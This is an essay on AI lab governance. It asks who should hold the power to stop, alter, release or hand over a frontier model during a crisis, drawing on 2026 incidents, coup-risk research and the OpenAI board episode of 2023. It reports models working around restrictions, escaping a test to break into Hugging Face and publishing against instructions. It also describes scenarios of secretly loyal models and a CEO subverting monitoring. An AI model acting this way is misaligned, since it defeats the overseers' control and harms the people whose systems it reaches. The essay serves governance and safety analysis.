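# Who should hold the controls of a lab's most capable model during a crisis

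## What there is to control, and how control can fail

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can build. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with written policies on severe risks, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The policies set thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous and describe how the company will keep unauthorised people away from its models.

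When something goes badly wrong with a lab's most capable model, someone has to decide whether to shut it down, change it, keep using it or give it to someone else. The decision-maker could be the chief executive, the board, a trust that appoints the board, a safety committee, a group of people with separate keys, a government or a joint body. These decisions differ enough that whoever is well suited to one may be a poor choice for another.

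### Weights, internal use and missing guardrails

Training a model produces a very large file of numbers, its weights. Anyone with a copy of that file and enough computers can run the model. Many labs keep the file private and let customers send requests to the model over the internet. The developer of a hosted model like this can update, restrict or withdraw it, and can see who is using it and for what (CTC Sentinel, a West Point counter-terrorism journal, 2026). Other developers publish the weights. Anyone with the hardware can then run the model, adapt it, share it or remove its ability to refuse requests, and the developer cannot recall it.

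The public does not always see a lab's strongest model. Internal deployment is a lab's use of a model for its own work, with or without a public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicted that the most advanced systems would be used first inside the companies that build them, and found that governance of such use appeared to be absent. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), customers get logged and metered access with few permissions, while employees may be able to rewrite the model's standing instructions, connect it to new tools and have it direct other AI systems. The same paper notes that most legal duties begin only when a company releases a system to outsiders. A crisis could therefore begin and end inside a lab before any regulator knew that the model existed.

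Guardrails are the training and filters that make a public model refuse harmful requests. Labs also work with versions that have no guardrails, sometimes called "helpful-only" models. One reason is that a lab cannot find out the worst a model could do if the model refuses to try. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that labs should guard these versions against their own senior executives as well as against thieves. A lab could route all access through a system that logs it, require several people to approve each use, or avoid making such versions at all. Avoiding them is hard because technical staff often fine-tune models (train them further on selected data), and any fine-tuning run could erode the guardrails.

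### Six controls

There are six controls, or practical powers, over a model. Each needs a holder, meaning a person or body whose consent is necessary or sufficient to use it.

| Control | What it covers | Who is well placed to judge | Can the lab undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Pausing, restricting or withdrawing the model | Whoever sees the danger first | Usually, at the cost of lost time |
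| Restart | Bringing the model back after a stop | People who can test whether the fault is gone | It can stop the model again, but harm done meanwhile remains |
| Use | Setting the model a task, or letting others do so | Managers for routine work; several independent people for dangerous work | It can end the use, but not the effects |
| Alter | Retraining the model, changing its instructions, removing guardrails | Technical staff, with reviewers from another team | Yes, if someone notices and a clean copy survives |
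| Release | Offering the model to the public, or publishing its weights | Company leaders together with safety evaluators | Yes for a hosted model, no for published weights |
| Hand over | Copying the weights to another organisation | The board, and perhaps a government | No |

An engineer on night duty who sees a model probing the company's network should be able to stop it at once. But that job doesn't prepare the engineer to judge whether a defence ministry should have a copy of the weights. Still other people should decide when to restart the model. A manager whose project is stalled has an incentive to believe that the fault is gone, so the decision is safer with someone who can test the repair and loses nothing by waiting.

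Alteration is probably the easiest of the six to hide. Forethought recommends that a lab take a digital fingerprint of the weights straight after training and store copies of the fingerprint in several places, so that anyone can check later whether the weights have changed.

### Why stopping differs from using

Stop power is the authority to pause, restrict or withdraw a model. Use power is the authority to direct it at a task, alter it or grant others access. One person may well hold both, but mistakes with one have very different consequences from mistakes with the other.

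In 2026 OpenAI was trying out, on internal work, a model that could run unsupervised for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff saw the model working around its restrictions, paused access, improved its training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. If the alarm had been false, the company would have lost little more than some working time. The model had also done something nobody could take back when it posted a research result on a public site, against its instructions. OpenAI withdrew the post quickly, but other people had already read it and built on it. The result was a harmless improvement to a training method, but a working cyberweapon could have spread in the same way.

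The rule has exceptions. Stopping the model can do lasting damage if people are depending on it, for example to defend a hospital's network during an attack. A holder can also abuse stop power by threatening to withdraw a model from customers who rely on it. And many uses are trivial. Still, the difference is a good reason to give stop power to more people than use power, and to treat restarting the model as cautiously as using it.

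### Five kinds of crisis

When a model behaves dangerously, whoever holds the controls needs to stop it first, and alter and restart it later. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could attack computer systems, and had made them more likely to comply for the test. The models got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. According to OpenAI's account of the incident (2026), OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted an internal prototype that had taken part, and restricted researchers' access to it. It also paused some training for two weeks, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. Someone with authority over only released products could not have ordered either measure.

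The power to stop a model is worth little once its weights are stolen, because the thief runs a separate copy that the lab cannot reach. The lab therefore has to control copying before a theft happens. *Closing the AI Security Gap* rates security at frontier labs as broadly adequate to disrupt criminal gangs and insiders, but not states. Even that protection sometimes fails, as two cases show, though neither involved stolen weights. SecureWorld's *Former Google Engineer Convicted of Stealing AI Trade Secrets for China* (2026) reports that a US jury convicted Linwei Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors said that Ding, a former Google engineer, took more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents. In April 2026, a small group from a private online forum gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model through a computer system for outside vendors, according to Daily Sabah's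 *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*. Anthropic had offered Mythos to only 40 large technology firms because it feared what hackers could do with it.

Misuse usually calls for a narrower response than withdrawing the model. In September 2026, three US agencies said that six companies based in China had extracted capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on an industrial scale through distillation, which trains one model on another's answers (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). A lab that finds such a campaign can close the accounts or alter the model so that its answers reveal less. Withdrawing the model would cut off every other customer and would not recover the capabilities already extracted. The case is harder if an executive is misusing the model, because that executive may also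 be the person with the authority to stop the misuse.

In a leadership fight, the model may be working normally while two groups claim the right to control it. OpenAI had such a fight in November 2023, when its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within a week. The sensible response is a partial freeze, in which ordinary service continues but nobody alters the model, copies the weights or grants new access until the dispute is over. A freeze works only if the engineers who run the systems know in advance whose orders to follow during it, and if neither faction can lift it alone.

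A government demand can concern any of the six controls. An order to withdraw a model requires only stopping it, while an order to supply a version without guardrails requires altering the model and allowing its use, and possibly handing it over. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson told Filan that no explicit checks would constrain a US administration that demanded models without guardrails for use throughout the government and the military, and that a handful of companies might be in a weak position to bargain. The government orders of 2026 have since made the question practical. A lab that receives such an order needs a holder of the controls who can establish whether the order is lawful, and who can comply with an order to stop the model without also conceding its use.

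### Capture and paralysis

Controls can fail through capture or paralysis. In capture, control passes, openly or covertly, to people who use it for their own ends and against the purpose of the arrangement. In paralysis, nobody acts in time because the people needed to exercise control are absent, divided or uninformed. Safeguards against capture often make paralysis more likely.

Requiring more people to agree makes the controls harder to capture but also harder to use. Suppose, with invented figures, that each person has a 5% chance of being corrupt or open to threats, and a 90% chance of answering the phone within the hour. A lab with a single holder then runs a 5% risk of capture and a 10% risk that nobody answers in time. If the lab instead requires five holders to all agree, an attacker has to win over every one of them, and the chance of that is about three in ten million if their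 weaknesses are independent. But the chance that all five answer within the hour is only 59%, and one corrupt holder can block a shutdown that everybody else wants.

The first of those results is too optimistic, because five executives share an employer, a source of information and a set of financial interests. One lie or one threat could sway all of them at once, which is a common-cause failure. A k-of-n rule, under which any three of the five are enough, for example, falls between the extremes.

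Separating the two powers helps more. The lab can let any one of the five holders stop the model but require all five to approve a dangerous use. In an emergency, at least one of them will almost certainly answer the phone. The drawback is more wrongful stops, because on the same figures there is about a 23% chance that at least one of the five is corrupt. Whether that is tolerable depends on how easily the lab can reverse a wrongful stop and whether a corrupt holder can repeat it.

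Ordinary guardrails involve a similar trade-off, because those meant to stop attackers can also block defenders, as the July incident showed. Hugging Face's responders first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' guardrails blocked their requests. A defender who pastes in attack code looks much like an attacker, as ElcomSoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face* recounts. The responders then turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which they ran on their own machines, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). They could do this because somebody had published a capable model that no company could withdraw.

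### How a small group could seize power

The most serious form of capture would extend beyond the lab. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that a few people, or even one, could use advanced AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. They mean AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and they name the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt this.

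Their argument starts from rulers' dependence on soldiers to follow orders and civil servants to carry out policy. These people's reluctance to do something illegal has often restrained a leader. An AI workforce could remove that restraint if its makers built it to obey one person. According to the report, this probably won't happen by default, since people will press for systems that follow the law. But leaders will probably press for systems that obey them, often with a respectable reason. A head of state who formally commands the army can ask why its robots should not obey. The designers may never settle what a system should do when the law and the commander conflict, and in a war or an emergency they may deploy it before anyone has insisted on an answer.

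A second route is secret loyalty, in which a system appears to serve its institution while working for someone else. A chief executive whose staff consisted largely of obedient AI systems could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would pass the loyalty on to the one it built, and so on, until systems with the hidden loyalty were running military equipment. Researchers have already trained models that hide a goal until they can act on it, though in 2025 this took a lot of technical work and others could easily discover it. Forethought worries that detection may fail in future because auditors will have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, or too little access to the model and its training data.

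The third risk, exclusive access to dangerous capabilities, bears most directly on who holds the controls. Unlike the other two, it doesn't depend on robots in the army or a hidden loyalty in the model. Rising costs, faster progress at the leading lab or a government merger could leave very few frontier projects. A company might restrict its most dangerous models to a few people, while its chief executive demanded unmonitored access for productivity and officials demanded it for national security. As AI takes over the research, fewer employees need access to the best models, and fewer can notice what the leaders do with them. A small group with far better hacking tools than anyone else might then seize military systems it had no part in building. Exclusive access also makes the other two risks easier to bring about, since someone who has it could ask the model how to insert a loyalty that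 nobody else would find.

Such a group would not need to control most of the armed forces. Davidson relies on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that a coup succeeds when soldiers come to expect it to, because nobody wants to be on the losing side of a bloodbath. In conversation with Filan, Davidson suggested that secretly loyal systems making up 10% of a force could be enough if the other 90% were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

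Davidson put the risk of this happening in the United States at about 10% and called the number "very made up". It came from supposing that a couple of the necessary steps were each around 40% likely, and Davidson wondered whether it should be higher, since a company and a head of state each offer a separate route. But a modern military would run hundreds of different AI systems, and its contractors would review the designs, so Davidson thought that spreading a hidden loyalty through all of them might prove impossible. In April 2025 the report described the dangerous capabilities as far beyond the AI of the day. Fifteen months later OpenAI's models were finding unknown flaws in real systems and using them to break into another company, so the hacking route is now much less speculative, though a largely automated army is still a forecast.

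### Sharing authority and access

Giving control to any single holder can be risky. Davidson thinks that in practice there are few effective checks on the chief executives of AI companies, and a government that took over a lab's powers would concentrate them in itself. Forethought therefore recommends spreading decisions out. Inside a lab, this means a strong, independent board and employees who keep some influence even after AI could replace them. Contracts between labs and governments should let either side veto an especially dangerous project or deployment, and regulation could require approval before certain steps. Countries could share authority through agreements like the wartime Quebec Agreement, under which the United States and Britain cooperated on the atomic bomb.

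Authority on paper may not be enough, because a board with weak tools cannot check an executive with strong ones. The report accordingly wants to share access to the models too, and in some cases to give trusted outsiders the same level of access as the company's own leaders. How widely depends on the capability:

- Help with strategy and general intellectual work should normally go to the public.
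- Skill at AI research should go to employees and auditors, so that nobody can build a hidden loyalty that others lack the means to detect.
- Hacking skill should go first to those who secure critical systems, under monitoring by several parties.
- Weapons development should stay closely held, with more than one government body overseeing it.

One objection to wider access is that a terrorist group or a foreign intelligence service could bribe, impersonate or hack any of the additional users. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026) reported that the Hugging Face break-in prompted fresh calls for curbs on the technology. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's co-founder and chief executive, instead concluded from the break-in that every defender everywhere should have broad access to AI.

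Forethought accepts the objection for the most dangerous capabilities, but replies that there are options between giving access to one user and giving it to everybody. A limited set of trusted parties, such as auditors, government testing institutes and members of different branches of government, can have access while several of them watch how the others use it. This keeps the capability from the general public without giving any one person a monopoly. Giving nobody access is safer only if no insider can get round the guardrails. If the guardrails fail, a single actor ends up with the capability, which is the outcome Forethought most wants to avoid.

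The reply is persuasive against a monopoly but weaker on the practical risk of leaks. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, outsiders got into Anthropic's Mythos through a vendor on the day the limited programme began, even though the access list was short and the programme's purpose was defensive. A leader bent on taking power could also dismantle the sharing first. Forethought concedes this, but answers that other powerful parties would resist losing their access, and that many people would only try to seize power if the opportunity came easily. Much depends on whether the lab shares hosted access or the model's weights. The lab can log hosted access and cut it off when a partner turns out to be careless or corrupt. Once it shares the weights, each recipient has its own copy of the model, which the lab can no longer stop.

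## Control by the chief executive

Unless a lab deliberately divides the controls, its chief executive holds most of them. Directors normally leave daily management to the chief executive, who can pause a training run, withdraw a product, approve a release or use the strongest model for an internal project without asking anyone. A law, a contract or the company's own rules may require someone else's approval for some decisions. Transferring the weights to another organisation is the decision most likely to need the board's approval, because the weights are among the company's most valuable assets.

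Other people still have to carry out the order. An order to stop the model goes to the engineers who run the computers. An order to remove its guardrails goes to research staff, who in a careful lab first need security staff to give them access to the weights. Any of these people can object, resign, or go to the board or the press, and the chief executive has to take them seriously because he or she cannot train a model alone. But if one employee refuses, the chief executive can usually give the job to someone else.

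Some labs give staff a formal way to object. Anthropic promised in an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which covers severe risks, to keep a Responsible Scaling Officer to whom staff could report breaches anonymously. It still publishes a reporting procedure that protects staff from retaliation, though it calls the policy as a whole a voluntary framework. According to the company, under an April 2026 revision, the trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors can request an outside review of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. These provisions make it more likely that somebody hears about a bad order, but they don't require a second person's consent before the order is carried out.

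### Why a lab might want one decision-maker

A chief executive can act quickly because there is no need to assemble a quorum. Responsibility is also clear, since everyone knows who made the decision, whereas the members of a committee that votes four to three to keep a dangerous model running can each blame the others. The chief executive hears from the security, research, legal and sales teams, and so may be the only person who knows the whole situation. The chief executive also has a budget and can move a hundred people onto fixing a model whose release a board could only forbid.

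These arguments support giving the chief executive the power to stop the model more than they support giving the same person sole power to decide how it is used. A lab seldom has to decide within the hour whether to give a defence ministry a copy of the weights. Knowing who is responsible for that decision also does little to help once the ministry has the copy.

Individual control also makes decisions vary more across the industry. One chief executive may pause for months where a committee would have settled for weeks, and another may release a model that a committee would have held back. This variation probably does harm overall, because a lab can release a dangerous model on its own but cannot make its rivals stop, so one reckless leader can do more damage than one cautious leader can prevent. If the whole industry is already heading for disaster, however, the variation could help, because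 a stubborn chief executive may be the only person willing to break with the other labs.

### Anthropic's pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced four restrictions on the company's own models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents them alongside a proposal for legislation that would impose similar duties on every frontier lab. Some news reports wrongly described the four restrictions as a single delayed release.

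| Measure | What Anthropic held back | When it resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed training | The first stage of training for its next model, from November to January | When the company is satisfied with security and alignment |
| Paused releases | General release of new frontier models | When its filters against misuse are good enough |
| Limited internal deployment | Full use of one frontier model inside the company | After more testing and stronger monitoring |
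| Waiting period | Use of each new frontier model in research to improve later ones | 14 days after training ends |

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reposts a passage about the training delay in which Amodei wrote "we recently decided" and mentioned no vote by the board or the trust, so it is unclear whether anyone else had to agree. Amodei added that no incident had prompted the delay and that six weeks was a substantial sacrifice when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

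The people who decided on the delay can also reverse it. Amodei called the company's actions "voluntary and unilateral", so Anthropic needs no regulator's permission to start training early. Anthropic will also judge for itself in January whether it has made enough progress, and Amodei said that the delay would continue if it had not, as reported in ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The board could overrule or replace the chief executive. A commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* argued that the directors of a public benefit corporation could win in court even if they expected a dismissal to cost shareholders a lot of money, as long as they had properly weighed the shareholders' interests. But a dismissal may not last. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, and he returned within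 a week.

Outsiders also have trouble checking that the pause is real. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of initial training and would have spent the next six weeks on later stages anyway. Another replied that somebody inside would expose a deception after such a public promise. The company has given embedded evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). This access might help them notice a secret training run, but it would not by itself entitle them to stop one.

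The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time the measures would gain. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) reported that the six-week training delay would add a median of only two to three days before dangerous capabilities arrive, though he thought the group's model was slightly too low. The gain is so small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The 14-day wait looked more useful. If the company kept it up throughout the period when AI is rapidly speeding up AI research, it would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which on the same model would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five.

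Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day offer almost too small for words. Even across the six further generations of Claude that Häggström supposes, the waits would total only twelve weeks. Both critics measure how much later dangerous AI would arrive, but Amodei said the training delay was mainly meant to improve alignment and the protection of the weights. Nobody has published an estimate of that benefit. It may depend less on the six weeks than on the staff assigned to the work. Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders.

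The episode is good evidence that a chief executive can hold back a model for safety reasons and put people to work on the problem. It is weaker evidence of what one would do in a crisis, because Anthropic chose when to act and had weeks to think. Investors didn't punish the decision either. Anthropic had been listed for less than two weeks, and its shares closed almost 16% higher that day, according to ABC News. The rise may have had other causes, because rumours of a codebreaking breakthrough at the company had spread over the weekend. A chief executive whose pause lowered the share price by as much would face a harder choice in January.

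The deeper objection is to letting one person choose at all. When Amodei first called for a slowdown in September 2026, Dave Karpf pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's own company was winning the race and was about to sell shares to the public. Karpf asked whether the industry should regulate itself, a question that applies even if Amodei was sincere. Amodei partly agrees, and wants the government to be able to block both releases and internal training that put the public at unacceptable risk. Lifland expects many disputed judgements but supports that power, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

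### Unauthorised changes at xAI

Anthropic's announcement assumes that a lab's leaders decide what happens to its model. That assumption failed twice in 2025 at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, by the company's own account. In February, users found that its chatbot, Grok, had standing instructions to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone, and the company removed it. Then, on 14 May, Grok began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said somebody had bypassed its review process and altered Grok's instructions at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time.

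After the May episode, xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub so that anyone could inspect changes. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the instructions without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

If xAI's account is right, its leaders lacked the full information that the case for a single decision-maker assumes. One employee could change a very widely used model's answers to the public, and in February users discovered the change. If the account is wrong, blaming staff was an easy way for leaders to disown a change they had wanted, and outsiders could not find out. In either case, the remedy is a record of who changed what and who approved it, kept where neither a rogue employee nor the chief executive can edit it.

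xAI's promises supply part of such a record. Published instructions let outsiders compare the official text with the model's behaviour, but they reveal nothing about changes to the weights or about versions that the company uses only internally. The promised review would restrain an employee acting alone. It would restrain the chief executive only if the reviewers could safely say no.

### How a chief executive could take power unnoticed

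The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Alex Kastner, 2025) describes an extreme case of this kind of abuse. The scenario takes place in 2027 at a fictional company, OpenBrain, where AI already does most of the research. The chief executive expects the government to step in soon and doesn't want to be pushed aside. He has private use of a model that has no guardrails and keeps no record of their conversations, and he asks it whether it could make the company's next model secretly loyal to him.

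In one scenario, a lab's model could corrupt the training of the next model if somebody gave it more access and switched off some of the monitoring. The chief executive has already collected many of the permissions this requires. He gets the rest from a few compliant employees in the security and alignment teams by telling them he is secretly investigating spies. His copies of the model then corrupt the training, and the next model appears to follow the company's published rules while actually serving him.

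The government steps in a few months too late. A committee takes over the company's decisions and removes the chief executive's special access, but its members rely on the disloyal model for advice. That model passes its loyalty to the chief executive on to its successor. The government closes rival American projects to concentrate computing power in one place, and when the rivals demand an audit, their weaker AI finds nothing. The chief executive ends up ruling the country without a coup, while the president keeps only a ceremonial role.

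Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming that AI itself does not take over. Their estimates are higher if they include small groups. These are guesses, as is Davidson's 10% for a seizure of power in the United States. His figure can't be compared directly with theirs because it covers a different event.

The scenario requires an ambitious chief executive, a company well ahead of its rivals, and AI whose goals its developers can choose but nobody can reliably check. Kastner acknowledges that the last condition is a problem for the chief executive too. He cannot be sure that the model is loyal to him, because an AI that was using him for its own purposes would look the same from outside. That might deter a cautious chief executive. The required lead is plausible, because even OpenBrain's three to six months,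 normally a modest advantage, could become decisive once AI makes research much faster.

The later part of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* is easier to doubt. In it, the model writes the chief executive's speeches, sabotages his rivals and promotes favourable stories on social media. A commenter on the LessWrong copy guessed, with low confidence, that such subtle manipulation would raise his odds of becoming dictator by at most a factor of ten. If those odds started at one in ten thousand, an invented figure, they would rise to at most one in a thousand. The commenter accepted that a disloyal model could do harm in many other ways, so the objection does not undermine the first half of the scenario.

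OpenBrain could have stopped the plot in that first half, but it had designed its monitors mainly to catch spies and hackers, not the chief executive. Kastner would give chief executives only the access their work requires, divide sensitive duties between people, require several people to approve dangerous access, and put tamper-proof oversight on every employee. No one person or AI should understand the whole monitoring system. Kastner thinks a sufficiently worried government could prevent this kind of takeover more easily than it could prevent AI from developing bad goals by accident.

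### A model that refuses its maker

Another safeguard would be to train the model to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, as the soldiers and officials whom AI had replaced could have done. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 to describe how its models should think and behave, includes a rule that Claude should not help any person or group seize illegitimate and extreme power, even if Anthropic asks. The constitution suggests judging legitimacy by whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, remains answerable to courts, elections or a free press, and acts openly.

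The constitution also gives Anthropic's official decision-making processes final authority over how Claude is trained and corrected. A faction inside the company that bypasses those processes has no more authority over Claude than someone who has stolen the weights. In either case, Claude should stop helping and become passive. It should not lie, sabotage anyone's work, copy itself elsewhere, or resist being shut down or retrained.

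OpenAI takes a somewhat different approach in its Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models. Since late 2025, the Model Spec has put root rules above anything a customer or user can tell the model to do. OpenAI also commits in it to red lines, including that nobody should use its models for mass surveillance. The root rules firmly limit customers, but OpenAI writes them, so they restrain its chief executive only to the extent that other people at the company have a say in changing them.

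A model that refuses could act faster than any committee, and it would be present at every request. But it might mistake a lawful emergency order for a seizure of power, or accept forged documents that make a seizure look lawful. In a leadership dispute like OpenAI's in 2023, both sides would claim to speak for the official process. Passive refusal limits the damage from a mistake, except to people relying on the model at the time.

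The more serious objection is that whoever can retrain the model can remove the rule. Anthropic's constitution does not prevent this, for good reason. If a model resisted every attempt to change it, nobody could correct its faults, including a mistaken idea of which orders are legitimate. The rule therefore restricts how a chief executive can use the model but not the power to retrain it. It also does little if the company keeps another version without the rule. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, with exceptions for some specialised ones, while OpenBrain's chief executive plotted with a private model that never refused. Kastner proposes requiring every sufficiently powerful model, including those for internal use, to follow the published rules.

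Defenders of the rule can reply that retraining a frontier model is hard to do alone. It takes data, a large amount of computing power, access to the weights and, for now, skilled people. Getting any of these could lead someone to ask questions, and can leave a record. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists reviews of code changes, automated monitoring of internal use and a review before internal deployment, and rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low. With measures like these in place, the rule gives a conspirator extra work, because a chief executive could otherwise ask the existing model for help without retraining it.

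The strength of the reply depends on who does the retraining. At OpenBrain, the employees who helped thought they were catching spies, and AI did the skilled work, which is the route to secret loyalty that Forethought warns of. The records might not look suspicious either, because labs retrain models constantly and sometimes make them more compliant for legitimate tests, as OpenAI did before the July break-in. Even the training data may look harmless. Kastner cites experiments in which one model passed preferences to another through data that seemed unrelated to those preferences, provided both models started from the same base model.

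The safeguard is strongest when the model needed for the retraining also has the rule, because that model could refuse to help remove it. The lab would also have to prevent the chief executive from accessing any guardrail-free version alone, and send alerts about unexplained changes to people the chief executive cannot dismiss.

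## OpenAI's board in November 2023

A company's directors can dismiss its chief executive, who normally cannot dismiss them. OpenAI's directors used that power against Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Less than five days later, Altman had his job back and most of the directors were leaving. This has been the most public test of the formal power of a frontier lab's board.

### The board and its powers

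OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it created a for-profit company under the non-profit to raise money from investors while capping their returns. The non-profit's board still governed the whole organisation. When announcing Altman's dismissal, OpenAI (2023) described the board's duty as advancing the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people across most work, benefits all of humanity. Because a non-profit has no owners, no investor could vote the directors out.

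Six people sat on the board. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at the company. The other three were independent and held no shares in it: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at a research centre at Georgetown University. Under the bylaws, a majority could remove any director by written consent, without a meeting or a warning.

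Three other directors had left earlier in 2023. If they had stayed, the four who voted to remove Altman would have been a minority on a board of nine. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, which records testimony from October 2025, Sutskever said that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had waited because he did not think it feasible while most of the board was friendly with Altman.

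Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board. GeekWire, a technology news site that went through more than 200 court documents, reported that Microsoft had an effective veto over "Major Decisions" such as a merger, a dissolution or a change of structure. That veto did not stop the directors from dismissing the chief executive without consulting Microsoft.

### Why the directors wanted Altman out

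Most of the directors' reasons concerned Altman's honesty. Toner and McCauley explained them in video testimony at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI and Altman of abandoning the company's charitable mission. Toner described a pattern of behaviour, rather than a single cause, involving Altman's candour and resistance to oversight, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout* (2026). McCauley spoke of repeated crises and said the board had "real doubts" about what Altman was telling it, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported.

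Two of the complaints bear directly on control over models. The first was that Toner and McCauley learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. Altman answered that the board had been discussing a chat product for months and that this was a research preview of existing technology, though he accepted that he had probably not emailed the directors about the release. The second concerned GPT-4 Turbo, which Altman announced in November 2023. Musk's lawyers contended that Altman had released it without a safety review and had falsely told colleagues that it did not need one.

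The evidence for the GPT-4 Turbo complaint was secondhand. At the independent directors' request, Sutskever had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Under questioning, Sutskever said he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review, or whether Altman had been for or against one. He had not spoken to several people who could have confirmed or denied what Murati told him, because it "didn't occur" to him. He had sent the memo as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

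Murati also testified that Altman told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive with her and others, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). But she called her concerns "completely management related", which makes it harder to present the dismissal as a dispute over dangerous AI. Altman attributed the conflict to misunderstandings and told the court he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

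### From Thursday to Tuesday

On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed the document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). They told Murati that night, which gave her less than a day to prepare.

At noon in California on Friday, the directors told Altman he was fired and immediately published the announcement. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had heard from Murati only minutes earlier. The announcement accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with the board and gave no example. Altman testified that the directors would not explain further in private either, and that he warned them a blog post would cause chaos (Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). The directors had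 also removed Brockman from the board but expected him to stay on as president. He resigned within hours, and so did the head of research, Jakub Pachocki.

By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. OpenAI's directors discussed his return and agreed in principle to resign, but the deadline passed without a deal. That weekend they also spoke to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed the merger and recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive". The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other first.

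On Sunday, Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. Murati was now working for their return, and she confirmed to Altman by text that D'Angelo knew she had rehired him. That night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, and said in a statement that it stood by its decision. Nadella then said publicly that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of the team.

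On Monday, OpenAI employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* reports that about 500 people had signed at first and more than 700 by the afternoon. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023); other reports put the count at 745. The news agency whose story ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) could not independently confirm that all the signatures came from employees, but only a very large error would have changed the result. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal, which left only three directors holding out.

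The signatories wanted the whole board to resign, new independent directors to be appointed, and Altman and Brockman to return. Otherwise they might leave for Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for everyone, according to the text in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*.

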